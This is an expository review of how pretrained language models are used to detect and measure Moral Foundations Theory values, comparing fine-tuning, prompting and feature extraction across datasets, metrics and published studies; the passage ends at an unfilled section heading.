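# Moral foundations in pretrained language models: fine-tuning, few-shot prompting and feature extraction compared

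## Moral foundations, two tasks and three ways to adapt a model

Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) is the psychological theory that moral judgement rests on several distinct intuitive concerns. The original list has five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004 to explain why moral codes around the world are alike in some respects and differ sharply in others. Computer scientists later adopted the theory for work on language models, which are programs that learn from large bodies of text to represent or produce language. Some want a model to recognise which concerns a text expresses, such as a political speech or social media post. Others want to know which concerns a model's own answers favour, and sometimes to change those answers.

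### The five foundations

In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) reduce the theory to four claims. Evolution has given people a rough draft of morality. The culture they grow up in edits that draft. Moral reactions are mostly quick intuitions, and the reasoning comes afterwards. There are several foundations because human ancestors faced several recurring social problems. They compare morality to taste. All human tongues have the same five kinds of receptor, yet cuisines vary enormously. Societies can likewise build very different moralities on the same foundations and leave some of them almost unused.

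The table lists each foundation with the problem that Graham and colleagues think produced it and an example violation. The violations paraphrase vignettes (short scenarios) that participants rated for wrongness in *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*.

| Foundation and its opposite | Recurring problem | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Care / harm | Protecting and caring for children | A woman remarks aloud on how fat another woman looks in her jeans |
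| Fairness / cheating | Gaining from two-way partnerships | A boy skips the queue because his friend works there |
| Loyalty / betrayal | Forming cohesive coalitions | An ambassador jokes abroad about how stupid people at home are |
| Authority / subversion | Forming useful relationships within hierarchies | An employee tries to undermine all her boss's ideas in front of others |
| Sanctity / degradation | Avoiding communicable diseases | A morgue worker eats his pizza off a dead body |

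The morgue is hardly everyday. The same concern appears in a milder form when people admire someone for treating the body as a temple.

Care and fairness are the *individualizing* foundations, because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are the *binding* foundations, which hold groups and institutions together. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) review research in which American liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives tend to score higher on the other three. A set of scores, one per foundation, is called a foundation profile. Researchers can compute one for a language model by giving it a questionnaire written for people.

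Graham and colleagues predicted that the list of foundations would change, and Haidt had already suggested liberty as a sixth. In 2023, Atari and colleagues made a larger revision, using data from 25 populations to split fairness in two. *Equality* covers intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcomes, and *proportionality* covers intuitions about rewarding people in proportion to their merit or contribution. For example, splitting a bonus equally among five colleagues satisfies equality, while splitting it by hours worked satisfies proportionality. A person can care about both, so a low score on one does not imply a high score on the other. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* describes proportionality as a bridge between liberal and conservative moral networks.

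Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality matters for language models because a dataset with a single fairness label gives the same label to a post demanding equal pay for everyone and to a post demanding that the hardest workers earn most. The literature is not always clear about what changed. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) describes the 36-item questionnaire of Atari and colleagues as an extension that adds liberty, but Atari and colleagues present six foundations, which include equality and proportionality but not liberty.

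Atari and colleagues report that a five-factor structure usually fits people's answers to the older questionnaire better than simpler structures do, but that the fit has stayed well below conventional thresholds. A comparison across 27 countries, using a shortened version, found that the scores did not support meaningful comparison between populations. If five scores do not cleanly summarise the answers of people in Iran or Pakistan, we should be slow to assume that they summarise a model's answers.

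MFT describes how people make moral judgements without establishing which are correct. Graham and colleagues call their project "descriptive, not normative". Matching a model's profile to that of a human group therefore makes the model more similar to that group, but not necessarily more ethical. Choosing the group is a moral or political decision that MFT gives no basis for making.

Some psychologists reject the idea of separate foundations. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) argue that moral judgement rests on one template, the perception that an intentional agent is harming a vulnerable victim, and that people disagree because they see harm in different places. They treat the foundations as categories of values rather than separate mechanisms in the mind. Womick, Kubin and colleagues support a related view in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*. Across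 twelve studies, they report that beliefs about who is especially vulnerable usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgement better than moral foundations did.

Language models are unlikely to settle that dispute. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) find that models represent the foundations along clearly separable directions, and they count this as support for the pluralist side. But models would presumably also represent jazz and folk along separable directions, and that wouldn't show that listeners have a separate mental module for each genre. Researchers can study how to recognise foundations in text under either view, because they need only categories that readers can apply with reasonable consistency.

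### Prediction and alignment

Zangari and colleagues give formal definitions of both tasks. Moral value prediction means learning a function from texts to sets of foundations. Write *X* for the possible texts and *D* for the set of labels. A classifier *M* takes a text *x* from *X* and returns a subset of *D*:

*M(x)* ⊆ *D*

Five foundations give 2⁵ = 32 possible answers, including the empty set for a text that expresses no moral concern. The survey uses ten labels because it counts the positive and negative sides of each foundation separately (care and harm, loyalty and betrayal). In practice, the answer is a row of ones and zeros, with one digit for each label. Some studies simplify the task by allowing only one label per text. To train a classifier, a researcher takes labeled texts and adjusts *M* to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get further from the labels.

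A classifier's performance also depends on where the test texts come from. A classifier trained on tweets is working in-domain when it labels other tweets and out-of-domain when it labels speeches in Congress. Out-of-domain testing is harder, and it is closer to what a social scientist with a new, unlabelled archive needs.

Moral value alignment starts from a model's response. The model receives a prompt *p*, together with any earlier conversation *s*, and produces a response *r*. An alignment function *f* then compares the response with the target values *d*:

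*r = M(s, p)*, and *f(r, d)* is small when the response fits the target

In the survey, "alignment" can mean computing *f* to measure how aligned a model is, without changing it, or adjusting the model *M* until *f* falls over a whole set of examples. A paper with "alignment" in its title therefore may or may not involve training.

The definition allows different choices of the target *d* and the function *f*. The target may be the values at stake in the prompt, in which case a good response takes them into account, or the profile of a human population. The function may return one number or several. Suppose a target population scores 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and a model scores 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The absolute gaps are 1, 0, 1, 2 and 1, which average 1.0. The average doesn't show that the model is furthest off on authority. A different *f*, such as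 one that squares the gaps, would give that gap more weight.

The sentence "You don't report a friend's mistake to the boss" can serve as an example for both tasks. It is based on the dilemma, mentioned by Zangari and colleagues, of whether to tell the truth about a friend's mistake at work.

In the prediction task, a classifier identifies which moral foundations the sentence expresses. If the annotators chose only loyalty, a classifier that returns {loyalty} is correct, while one that returns {loyalty, authority}, perhaps because of the word "boss", has added a wrong label. The score does not depend on whether one should report the friend.

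In alignment, the same sentence becomes a questionnaire item. The researcher asks a model how far it agrees, from 0 to 5, and the model answers 1. If people in the target population answer 4 on average, the gap on this item is 3. The same answer would leave no gap for a population that averages 1. Training could move the model's answer towards 4, but the correct label in the prediction task would still be {loyalty}. A model can therefore be excellent at spotting appeals to loyalty and still give them almost no weight in its own answers, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

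### Encoder and generative models

A pretrained language model has learned general patterns of language before researchers adapt it to morality. It stores these patterns in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most of the work on moral foundations uses two model designs.

An encoder model turns a text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent its content. BERT, the best-known example, processes a whole passage at once and uses the words on both sides of each word to represent it. Its smaller version has 110 million weights and produces 768 numbers for each word or word fragment. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so researchers usually add a classifier that converts them into labels.

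A generative model, such as GPT, Claude or Llama, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words before it. Generative models are usually far larger than encoders. Llama 2, an open model from 2023, came in versions with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. Because a generative model accepts instructions in ordinary language, it can fill in a questionnaire or name the foundations in a post without any new component. A few models, such as T5, combine an encoder with a part that generates text.

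The designs suit different tasks. An encoder with a classifier outputs labels and has no natural way to output a degree of agreement with a statement, so studies of a model's own values have tended to use generative models.

### Fine-tuning, prompting and feature extraction

Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model's weights by training it further on a smaller dataset chosen for the task. For prediction, the researcher adds an output layer with one score per foundation and trains it together with some or all of the layers beneath. This requires texts, often thousands, that people have labelled with foundations. The labels are expensive because annotators need instruction and frequently disagree. For alignment, the training data may instead be example answers that express the desired values, or pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces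 its own answers and a reward signal favours some over others.

Prompting leaves all the weights fixed. The researcher writes an instruction, and the model answers using what it has already learned. In a zero-shot prompt, the researcher might define the five foundations and ask which of them the sentence about the friend's mistake expresses. In a few-shot prompt, the researcher would put several posts with their correct labels before the question. Prompting therefore needs few or no labelled examples, though the researcher still needs a labelled test set to check the answers. In alignment work, researchers can use prompts to measure a model's moral profile with questionnaire items, or to shift it by telling the model to answer as a particular kind of person would. The shift doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless the prompt is included again.

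Feature extraction also leaves the pretrained model fixed, but uses its internal vectors instead of its written answer. Researchers usually then train a small classifier or regression on those vectors. A linear classifier that maps BERT's 768 numbers to five foundation scores has 3,845 parameters to train (5 × 768 weights plus 5 constants), compared with 110 million in BERT itself. Zangari and colleagues recommend the approach where labelled data are scarce or full fine-tuning would take too much computation. However, the vectors were formed for general language use, and if they carry little information about, say, sanctity, the small classifier cannot add it.

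Some studies use the vectors without training a classifier. Yu and colleagues feed a model short scenarios that violate care, average the resulting vectors, and subtract the average for scenarios of other kinds:

*v* = mean(vectors for care) − mean(vectors for the contrast scenarios)

The result, *v*, is a direction in the model's internal space. Once *v* is scaled to length one, a new text's score is how far its vector extends along that direction. Finding this direction still requires scenarios labelled by whether they concern care. Activation steering adds such a direction to the model's internal vectors while it runs, which can change the output without changing the weights.

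Access to a model often determines which method researchers can use, regardless of accuracy. Prompting only requires sending text to the model, so it works with commercial systems whose weights are secret. Fine-tuning and feature extraction require either the weights or a service from the developer that trains the model or provides vectors.

Researchers usually fine-tune encoders and prompt generative models, though neither method is limited to that kind of model. Developers routinely fine-tune generative models, and Yu and colleagues extracted vectors from 14 of them. The usual pairing arose partly because early encoders such as BERT could do little with a specific task until someone fine-tuned them. It makes results hard to interpret, because if a fine-tuned encoder beats a prompted generative model at recognising loyalty, the difference could come from the method of adaptation, but also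 from the model's design, its size, its pretraining text or the amount of labelled data. A fair test of the method would use the same model throughout.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Prediction studies report a few standard measures, illustrated here with an invented example. A classifier gives each of ten posts a loyalty score between 0 and 1. The four posts that annotators marked as expressing loyalty score 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The other six score 0.70, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05.

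To turn scores into labels, the researcher sets a threshold, say 0.50. The classifier then flags five posts, three of them correctly.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that deserve the flag: 3/5 = 0.60.
- **Recall** is the share of true loyalty posts that the classifier finds: 3/4 = 0.75.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.90/1.35 = 0.67. It is high only when both are high.

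Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right on 60% of posts while finding no examples of loyalty. It might score far higher on a realistic collection, since most everyday text does not appeal to any particular foundation.

F1 depends on the threshold, so it can rise without the classifier getting any better. At a threshold of 0.25, the same classifier flags seven posts, including all four true positives. Precision falls to 0.57, recall rises to 1.00, and F1 rises to 0.73.

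**AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this dependence by considering all thresholds together. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen loyalty post scores higher than a randomly chosen non-loyalty post. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the loyalty post scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.50 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.00. A classifier can have a high AUC and a poor F1 if it ranks posts well but its threshold is badly placed. A few labelled examples from the new domain may be enough to correct the threshold.

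A fine-tuned encoder produces scores, so researchers can calculate both F1 and AUC and tune the threshold. A generative model that answers "yes" or "no" gives only labels, which are enough for F1, but a comparable AUC needs a graded score from the model or the probabilities behind its answer. Studies with several foundations also have to combine the results. A macro-averaged F1 gives each foundation equal weight, so failing on a rare one such as sanctity lowers the score as much as failing on a common one. A micro-averaged F1 pools all the decisions, so the common foundations have the most influence on the score.

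## Which models, tasks and datasets the studies used

Zangari and colleagues surveyed the field up to 2024, recording the model, task, data and method of 19 studies. They released the survey as a preprint that year and later published it in *AI & Society*. Researchers in these studies mostly fine-tuned encoders to predict the foundations in a text, and mostly used prompting or feature extraction to examine a model's own values. We can learn little from this pattern about which method works best, because the model, task and data usually changed along with the method.

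### Moral-driven and moral-targeted models

Zangari and colleagues sort the studies by the stage at which MFT is applied. In a *moral-driven* study, researchers apply it during training, by adjusting a model's weights using data with moral labels. The model can then label new texts without further reference to the theory. For example, a BERT model trained on posts marked as care or harm can score a new post for both. In a *moral-targeted* study, researchers leave the pretrained model unchanged and use the theory only to question the model or interpret its output. They might ask GPT-3 whether it is acceptable to lie to protect someone's feelings, then work out whether the answer appeals to fairness or to loyalty.

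Feature extraction is hard to classify under this scheme. *Contextualized moral inference* (Xie, Hirst and Xu, 2020) predicted how people judge short moral scenarios by training small classifiers on vectors from S-BERT, a version of BERT that produces one vector for a whole sentence. Zangari and colleagues class the study as moral-targeted because S-BERT's weights stayed fixed. But the classifiers learned from scenarios with moral labels, so training did use MFT. The study would count as moral-driven if "the model" included the classifiers as well as S-BERT.

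### Questionnaires, word lists, vignettes and labelled texts

The table lists the main resources, with the sizes that Zangari and colleagues give.

| Resource | Kind | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-30) | Questionnaire | 30 items | Six items for each of the five original foundations |
| Its 2023 successor (MFQ-2) | Questionnaire | 36 items | Six items each for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity |
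| Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) | Word list | 324 entries | Words and phrases for the five foundations |
| MFD 2.0 | Word list | 2,014 words | One moral category per word |
| Extended MFD (eMFD) | Word list | 35,985 text samples | Words from English news articles, weighted by probability |
| Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV) | Vignettes | 132 scenarios | One violated foundation per scenario |
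| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (MFTC) | Labelled texts | 35,108 tweets | Ten moral labels and "non-moral" |
| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus (MFRC) | Labelled texts | 16,123 posts | Six foundations, "thin morality" and "non-moral" |
| Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC) | Labelled texts | 38,000 prompt–reply pairs | Foundations behind each reply |

In half of the MFQ-30, respondents rate how relevant different considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the other half, they rate how far they agree with moral statements, such as the claim that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed. Two extra questions identify inattentive respondents.

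Atari and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 5 for scoring answers, while *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) uses a scale from 1 to 6 and adds up the six items for each foundation. It reports a mean care score of 26.7 for 1,282 Norwegian respondents, which is 4.45 per item, or 3.45 on the 0–5 scale. Anyone comparing profiles across papers should therefore check the scale first.

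For the MFQ-2, Atari and colleagues dropped the relevance questions, which had reduced internal consistency and confused some researchers. Respondents instead rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. Zangari and colleagues wrongly add liberty to the MFQ-2 and also include a liberty item among their examples from the original questionnaire, but neither questionnaire produces a liberty score. None of the 19 studies used the MFQ-2, but Andersen and Dichas report that Aksoy gave it to multilingual models in eight languages in 2025.

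A researcher using a word list counts how often words from each category appear in a text. "Abused" counts towards harm, for example, and "anarchy" towards subversion. The method needs no training and is easy to check, but it ignores context. "I could never hurt you" contains a harm word but expresses care. Two of the 19 studies used word lists to score what generative models wrote, so their results depend on both the model and the quality of the list.

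The eMFD is both a word list and a set of labelled texts. The size given in the table is the number of news text samples, which some researchers use directly to train classifiers. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of datasets and prompts for classifying morals and values, lists 34,262 of these samples.

The vignettes are much cleaner than social media posts because their designers wrote each one to violate a single foundation and then checked it with human participants. They average about 17 words. But 132 scenarios are very few for fine-tuning a model with 110 million weights, so they are better suited to testing or to training a small classifier.

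The Twitter corpus combines seven collections, including tweets about Black Lives Matter, Hurricane Sandy and the 2016 US presidential election. It labels the two sides of each foundation separately, such as care and harm, which gives ten moral labels. Some researchers keep all ten, while others merge each pair, which leaves five. Scores on five labels are not comparable with scores on ten, even on the same tweets.

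The Reddit corpus covers 12 forums about US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. Its labels replace fairness with equality and proportionality, and add "thin morality" for moral judgements that fit no particular foundation. A classifier trained on the Twitter corpus has a single fairness label, so researchers must merge equality and proportionality before testing it on Reddit posts.

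Two studies that name the same dataset may not have run the same test. Chen and colleagues count 17,886 texts in the Reddit corpus, about 1,800 more than Zangari and colleagues. For the Moral Integrity Corpus, Chen and colleagues count 11,375 texts, but they classify short moral rules rather than pairs of prompts and replies. They also treat liberty as a label in that corpus and in the vignettes, where Zangari and colleagues describe only five foundations.

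The datasets are not fully independent of each other. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of datasets for moral judgement, reports that new datasets build on old ones and both reinforce and obscure their shortcomings. Among the moral foundations datasets, for example, the Moral Integrity Corpus extends Social Chemistry 101, an earlier collection of social norms. MoralArg, a set of 230,000 argumentative texts, gets its labels from a lexicon that links foundations to Wikipedia concepts. A classifier trained on MoralArg may partly learn to reproduce the lexicon, including its mistakes.

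### The 19 studies in the survey

The next table condenses the survey's list. For alignment, it separates the studies that only measured a model from the one study that trained one. Two of the studies in the table use adversarial training, which trains a model to represent texts from different sources so similarly that a second classifier can't distinguish the sources.

| Study | Model | Task | Data | Method |
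|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral-driven** | | | | |
| Kobbe and colleagues (2020) | BERT, S-BERT | Prediction | MFTC, MFD, debate arguments | Fine-tuning |
| Roy and Goldwasser (2021) | BERT with logical rules | Prediction | Tweets by US politicians | Fine-tuning |
| Alshomary and colleagues (2022) | BERT with an argument generator | Prediction, writing arguments | MoralArg | Fine-tuning |
| Bulla and colleagues (2022) | SqueezeBERT | Prediction | MFTC | Fine-tuning |
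| Liscio and colleagues (2022) | BERT | Prediction | MFTC | Further pretraining, fine-tuning |
| Pacheco and colleagues (2022) | BERT with logical rules | Prediction | Tweets about Covid-19 vaccines | Fine-tuning |
| Trager and colleagues (2022) | BERT | Prediction | MFRC, MFTC | Fine-tuning |
| Guo and colleagues (2023) | BERT | Prediction | MFTC, other tweets, eMFD news | Fine-tuning, adversarial training |
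| Rao and colleagues (2023) | BERT | Prediction | MFTC, other tweets | Fine-tuning |
| Preniqi and colleagues (2024) | BERT | Prediction | MFTC, MFRC, Facebook comments | Fine-tuning, adversarial training |
| Dognin and colleagues (2024) | OpenAssistant 12B | Alignment (trained) | MIC | Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning |
| **Moral-targeted** | | | | |
| Xie and colleagues (2020) | S-BERT | Prediction | MFV, film clips, a third set | Feature extraction |
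| Kennedy and colleagues (2021) | BERT | Alignment (measured) | Facebook posts, MFQ-30 scores, word lists | Feature extraction |
| Fraser and colleagues (2022) | Delphi, based on T5 | Alignment (measured) | MFQ-30 | Zero-shot prompting |
| Abdulhai and colleagues (2023) | GPT-3 | Alignment (measured) | MFQ-30 | One-shot prompting |
| Hämmerl and colleagues (2023) | S-BERT | Alignment (measured) | MFQ-30 | Feature extraction |
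| Simmons (2023) | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, OPT | Alignment (measured) | Moral scenarios, word lists | Zero-shot prompting |
| Carrasco-Farre (2024) | Claude 3 Opus | Alignment (measured) | Persuasive arguments, eMFD | Zero-shot prompting |
| Jiang and colleagues (2024) | BERT-based classifier, Social-PLM | Prediction | Tweets about Covid-19 | Feature extraction |

Of the 19 studies, 11 are moral-driven and 8 are moral-targeted. Ten of the moral-driven studies fine-tune an encoder to predict foundations. The other, by Dognin and colleagues, is the only one of the 19 that trains a model towards moral values. Four of the moral-targeted studies prompt a generative model, and the other four extract features from an encoder. No study uses a generative model to predict the foundations in a text, and none prompts an encoder.

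Zangari and colleagues summarise the pattern in similar terms. They observe that moral-driven studies rely exclusively on fine-tuning, but this follows almost entirely from their definition of a moral-driven study as one that trains the model. The choice of encoders for prediction is a finding about the literature, because no such definition requires it.

They also report that moral-targeted studies use "few-shot prompting", which they define to include prompts with no examples. Three of the four prompting studies gave no examples, and the fourth, by Abdulhai and colleagues, gave GPT-3 a single fixed example that showed how to format an answer. The list therefore contains no evidence about few-shot prompting in the usual sense, with several worked examples.

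Several studies also don't fit their rows well. Xie and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both use fixed features for prediction, so their studies are exceptions to the link between moral-targeted work and alignment. The Jiang study is a weaker exception than it seems, because it relied on moral training done by another team. Jiang and colleagues labelled their tweets with a classifier that Guo and colleagues had built by fine-tuning BERT on moral foundation labels.

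Kennedy and colleagues used BERT vectors of people's Facebook posts to predict their answers to the MFQ-30. The dataset had 107,798 posts by 2,691 participants. The study tests how much people's writing reveals about their values, not what values BERT has. It is closer to prediction than to alignment, although it predicts a person's score rather than a text's label.

Fraser and colleagues used a moral questionnaire to ask Delphi about its values. Delphi's developers had already fine-tuned it on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations. Those judgements had no foundation labels, but they presumably shaped its answers.

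### Why the method changes with the model and the task

BERT needs at least a small trained classifier before it can label moral foundations, so a researcher who chose it in 2021 could fine-tune it or extract features from it, but could not get labels by prompting alone.

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, so most users could do little except prompt it. Limited access can't fully explain the use of prompting, though, because Simmons also used only prompts with OPT, whose weights researchers could download.

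The research question probably mattered more there. Training a model on moral data could change which foundations it favours, which is a good reason to prefer prompting or feature extraction when measuring its existing alignment. For prediction, such a change doesn't matter as long as the labels improve.

The available data reinforced these habits. The Twitter corpus has the tens of thousands of labelled examples needed for fine-tuning. The MFQ-30 consists of 30 opinion questions, so it suits a model that can answer questions. Timing also mattered, since the encoder studies begin in 2020 and the studies of generative models all date from 2022 or later.

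We can't compare fine-tuning with prompting by setting the BERT classifier of Preniqi and colleagues against the largest GPT-3 model tested by Abdulhai and colleagues, because the two studies have no common score. Preniqi and colleagues score labels on social media posts with F1, while Abdulhai and colleagues compare questionnaire answers with those of human groups. Even with a common score, we couldn't tell whether the method or the model had produced a difference, because the GPT-3 model has 175 billion weights, about 1,600 times as many as the standard small BERT.

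Dognin and colleagues come closer to a useful comparison because they test their trained system against Llama models on the same task. But their system runs on OpenAssistant, so it differs from the Llama models in both the underlying model and the training. Fine-tuning and feature extraction seem easier to compare because researchers have used both with encoders for prediction, but the datasets still differ. The fine-tuning studies mostly used social media posts, while Xie and colleagues used short scenarios written or selected to illustrate moral violations.

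We therefore can't infer from the ten fine-tuned encoders that fine-tuning is the best way to predict moral foundations. Their number reflects what researchers were able to do and chose to try. Untested alternatives may be worse, but this count isn't evidence that they are.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

None of the 19 studies used generative models for prediction, but other work soon did. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rathje and colleagues that prompted GPT-4 to recognise foundations. Two papers from 2025 use the same approach. *Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla and Mongiovi, 2025) compares generative models with human annotators, and *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) compares prompted generative models with fine-tuned transformers on Twitter and Reddit data.

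The following studies depart from the survey's pattern.

| Study | Model | Task | Data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla and Mongiovi (2025) | Six generative models, including Llama-70B and GPT-4 | Prediction | Texts with human annotations | Zero-shot prompting |
| *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) | Generative models, fine-tuned transformers | Prediction | Twitter and Reddit posts | Prompting, fine-tuning |
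| Chen and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and others | Prediction | Eight moral foundations datasets | Prompting, fine-tuning |
| Yu and colleagues (2026) | 14 generative models | Internal representation of foundations | Moral scenarios | Feature extraction, activation steering |
| Andersen and Dichas (2026) | Six open generative models | Alignment (measured and shifted) | Norwegian MFQ-30 | Prompting, activation steering |

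Training models towards moral values has also become more common. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning on replies paired with a moral judgement and the foundations behind it. When the judgement is unfavourable, the data can also include a revised reply. Other recent work still measures models' values without training towards them. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, elicits value judgements from a wide range of models and compares them with those of a nationally representative human sample.

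*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* tests fine-tuning and prompting on the same task, which is an improvement, and finds that fine-tuning works better. But it compares prompted generative models with specialised transformers trained for the task, so the model and the method differ together. The comparison may be exactly what a social scientist choosing between those two systems needs. It doesn't establish how the generative models would have performed if they had been fine-tuned.

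Chen and colleagues separate the effects of fine-tuning and prompting more cleanly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's paid service on 50, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 examples, and gave each version the same prompt as the original model, so any consistent difference between the versions should come from the training. They also tested prompts with several labelled examples, including at least one positive and one negative case for each foundation. This is few-shot prompting in the usual sense, which none of the 19 earlier studies used. The fine-tuning comparison covers only one commercial model, and a larger or open model might respond differently to the same training.

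Andersen and Dichas made a similar comparison for alignment. They gave the same models the same questionnaire and tried to shift the answers either by describing a persona in the prompt or by activation steering. But they built each steering direction from only one pair of contrasting sentences and added it at the same layer in every model, so the comparison may underestimate activation steering.

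## Fine-tuning encoder models to recognise moral foundations

Researchers who fine-tune encoders to recognise moral foundations mostly follow the same basic procedure, but differ in how many classifiers they train, how they handle rare foundations and whether they test on new kinds of text. New kinds of text cause the most difficulty. When tested on tweets for fairness, one BERT classifier trained on tweets reached an F1 of 0.82, while another trained on Reddit comments reached only 0.35.

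### From a text to a set of labels

To label the sentence "You don't report a friend's mistake to the boss", software first splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and adds a marker at the start. It also cuts long texts short. *MoralBERT* (Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2024) kept at most 150 tokens per post. The encoder then represents every token, including the marker, as a vector. Each layer updates every vector using the others, so by the last layer the marker's vector carries information from the whole sentence.

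Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, built their classifier on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Mformer feeds the marker's 768 numbers through a small network with two outputs, "present" and "absent", and converts these into probabilities. A classifier that handles all the foundations at once instead has one output *z* per foundation. The sigmoid function converts each output into a score between 0 and 1:

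σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The five scores needn't add up to 1, because a text can express several foundations or none.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss called binary cross-entropy:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σ_c [ *y*ₙ_c log σ(*z*ₙ_c) + (1 − *y*ₙ_c) log(1 − σ(*z*ₙ_c)) ]

Here *N* is the number of training texts, *c* runs over the foundations, and *y*ₙ_c is 1 if text *n* has label *c* and 0 otherwise. The first term applies only when a foundation is present and penalises a low score, while the second applies only when it is absent and penalises a high score.

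Suppose a half-trained classifier gives the example sentence 0.80 for loyalty, 0.40 for authority, 0.20 for fairness, 0.10 for care and 0.05 for sanctity, and the annotators chose only loyalty. The penalties, in the same order, are 0.22, 0.51, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.05. Authority contributes almost half the total, so the next update lowers the authority score more than it changes any other. The update changes the encoder's weights as well as the new output layer.

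Rare foundations complicate the training. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, report that at least half the annotators saw purity in only 323 of 16,123 comments. A classifier can keep its loss low on such data by giving every comment a purity score near zero. Researchers therefore make mistakes on rare labels cost more. Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023), in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning*, multiply the first term of the loss by a weight:

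*w*_c = (number of texts without *c*) / (number of texts with *c*)

A foundation that appears in 10% of texts gets a weight of 9. A classifier that could not tell the texts apart would score them all 0.10 after ordinary training and 0.50 after weighted training. Weighted scores therefore do not estimate probabilities. At the usual threshold of 0.50, a classifier trained with weights will flag more texts, which raises recall and usually lowers precision.

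A threshold of 0.50 gives the example sentence only the loyalty label, while 0.35 adds authority. *Less Is Moral* (2026) tunes a separate threshold for each label on a validation set. In one case study, Nguyen and colleagues assigned each foundation to the 20% of posts that scored highest for it, whatever their absolute scores, because they cared more about precision than recall.

*A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (2026) trains ModernBERT, a newer encoder, to rate the strength of the moral signal from 0 to 4 instead of making a yes-or-no decision. Each input pairs a scenario with the name of a foundation, so one model can cover every foundation.

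### One classifier or several

A researcher can train one encoder with an output for each foundation, or a separate encoder for each foundation. MoralBERT uses a separate copy of BERT for each virtue and vice of six foundations (the usual five plus liberty). The twelve copies have about 1.3 billion weights in total, while a shared model would need about 110 million.

In the published comparisons, however, separate encoders do better. Trager and colleagues trained BERT both ways on their Reddit corpus, using the labels that at least half the annotators chose. The table gives the F1 scores from a later revision of their paper.

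| Label | Separate classifiers | One shared classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Equality | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Proportionality | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Loyalty | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Authority | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Purity | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Thin morality | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Separate classifiers score higher than the shared one on all seven labels, but by only 0.04 on average. The scores also vary between test splits, with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.07, so the difference on any single label is weak evidence. Separate classifiers mostly still score higher when Trager and colleagues look at French politics, US politics and everyday life separately. Authority in French politics is an exception, with 0.20 for the separate classifier and 0.26 for the shared one.

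Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger gap. From 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments, they set aside a tenth for testing and trained Mformer's five classifiers on the rest. The AUC on the test texts was between 0.83 and 0.85 for every foundation. A shared version scored 10.7% to 19.3% lower, which puts it at about 0.76 at best. Logistic regression on fixed sentence vectors reached 0.76 to 0.81 on the same test, so the shared version did no better than a method that doesn't fine-tune the encoder. This result is suspiciously poor, and may mean that the shared version trained badly rather than that the foundations interfere with each other.

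Preniqi and colleagues also tried both designs. They describe the shared classifier as significantly weaker, which they attribute to the overlap between foundations, but they publish scores only for the separate classifiers. Overlap could also help, because knowing that a text appeals to loyalty helps predict whether it appeals to authority. *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (Liscio, Dondera and colleagues, 2022) uses a shared classifier for roughly this reason, citing earlier work in which modelling the relations between values improved results.

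Model size may matter too. When Trager and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, a far larger generative model, the shared classifier matched or beat the separate ones on five of the seven labels, scoring 0.31 against 0.22 for purity. Separate classifiers look like the safer choice for an encoder the size of BERT, if the researcher has enough storage and computing power for them, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule.

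### Transfer between topics on Twitter

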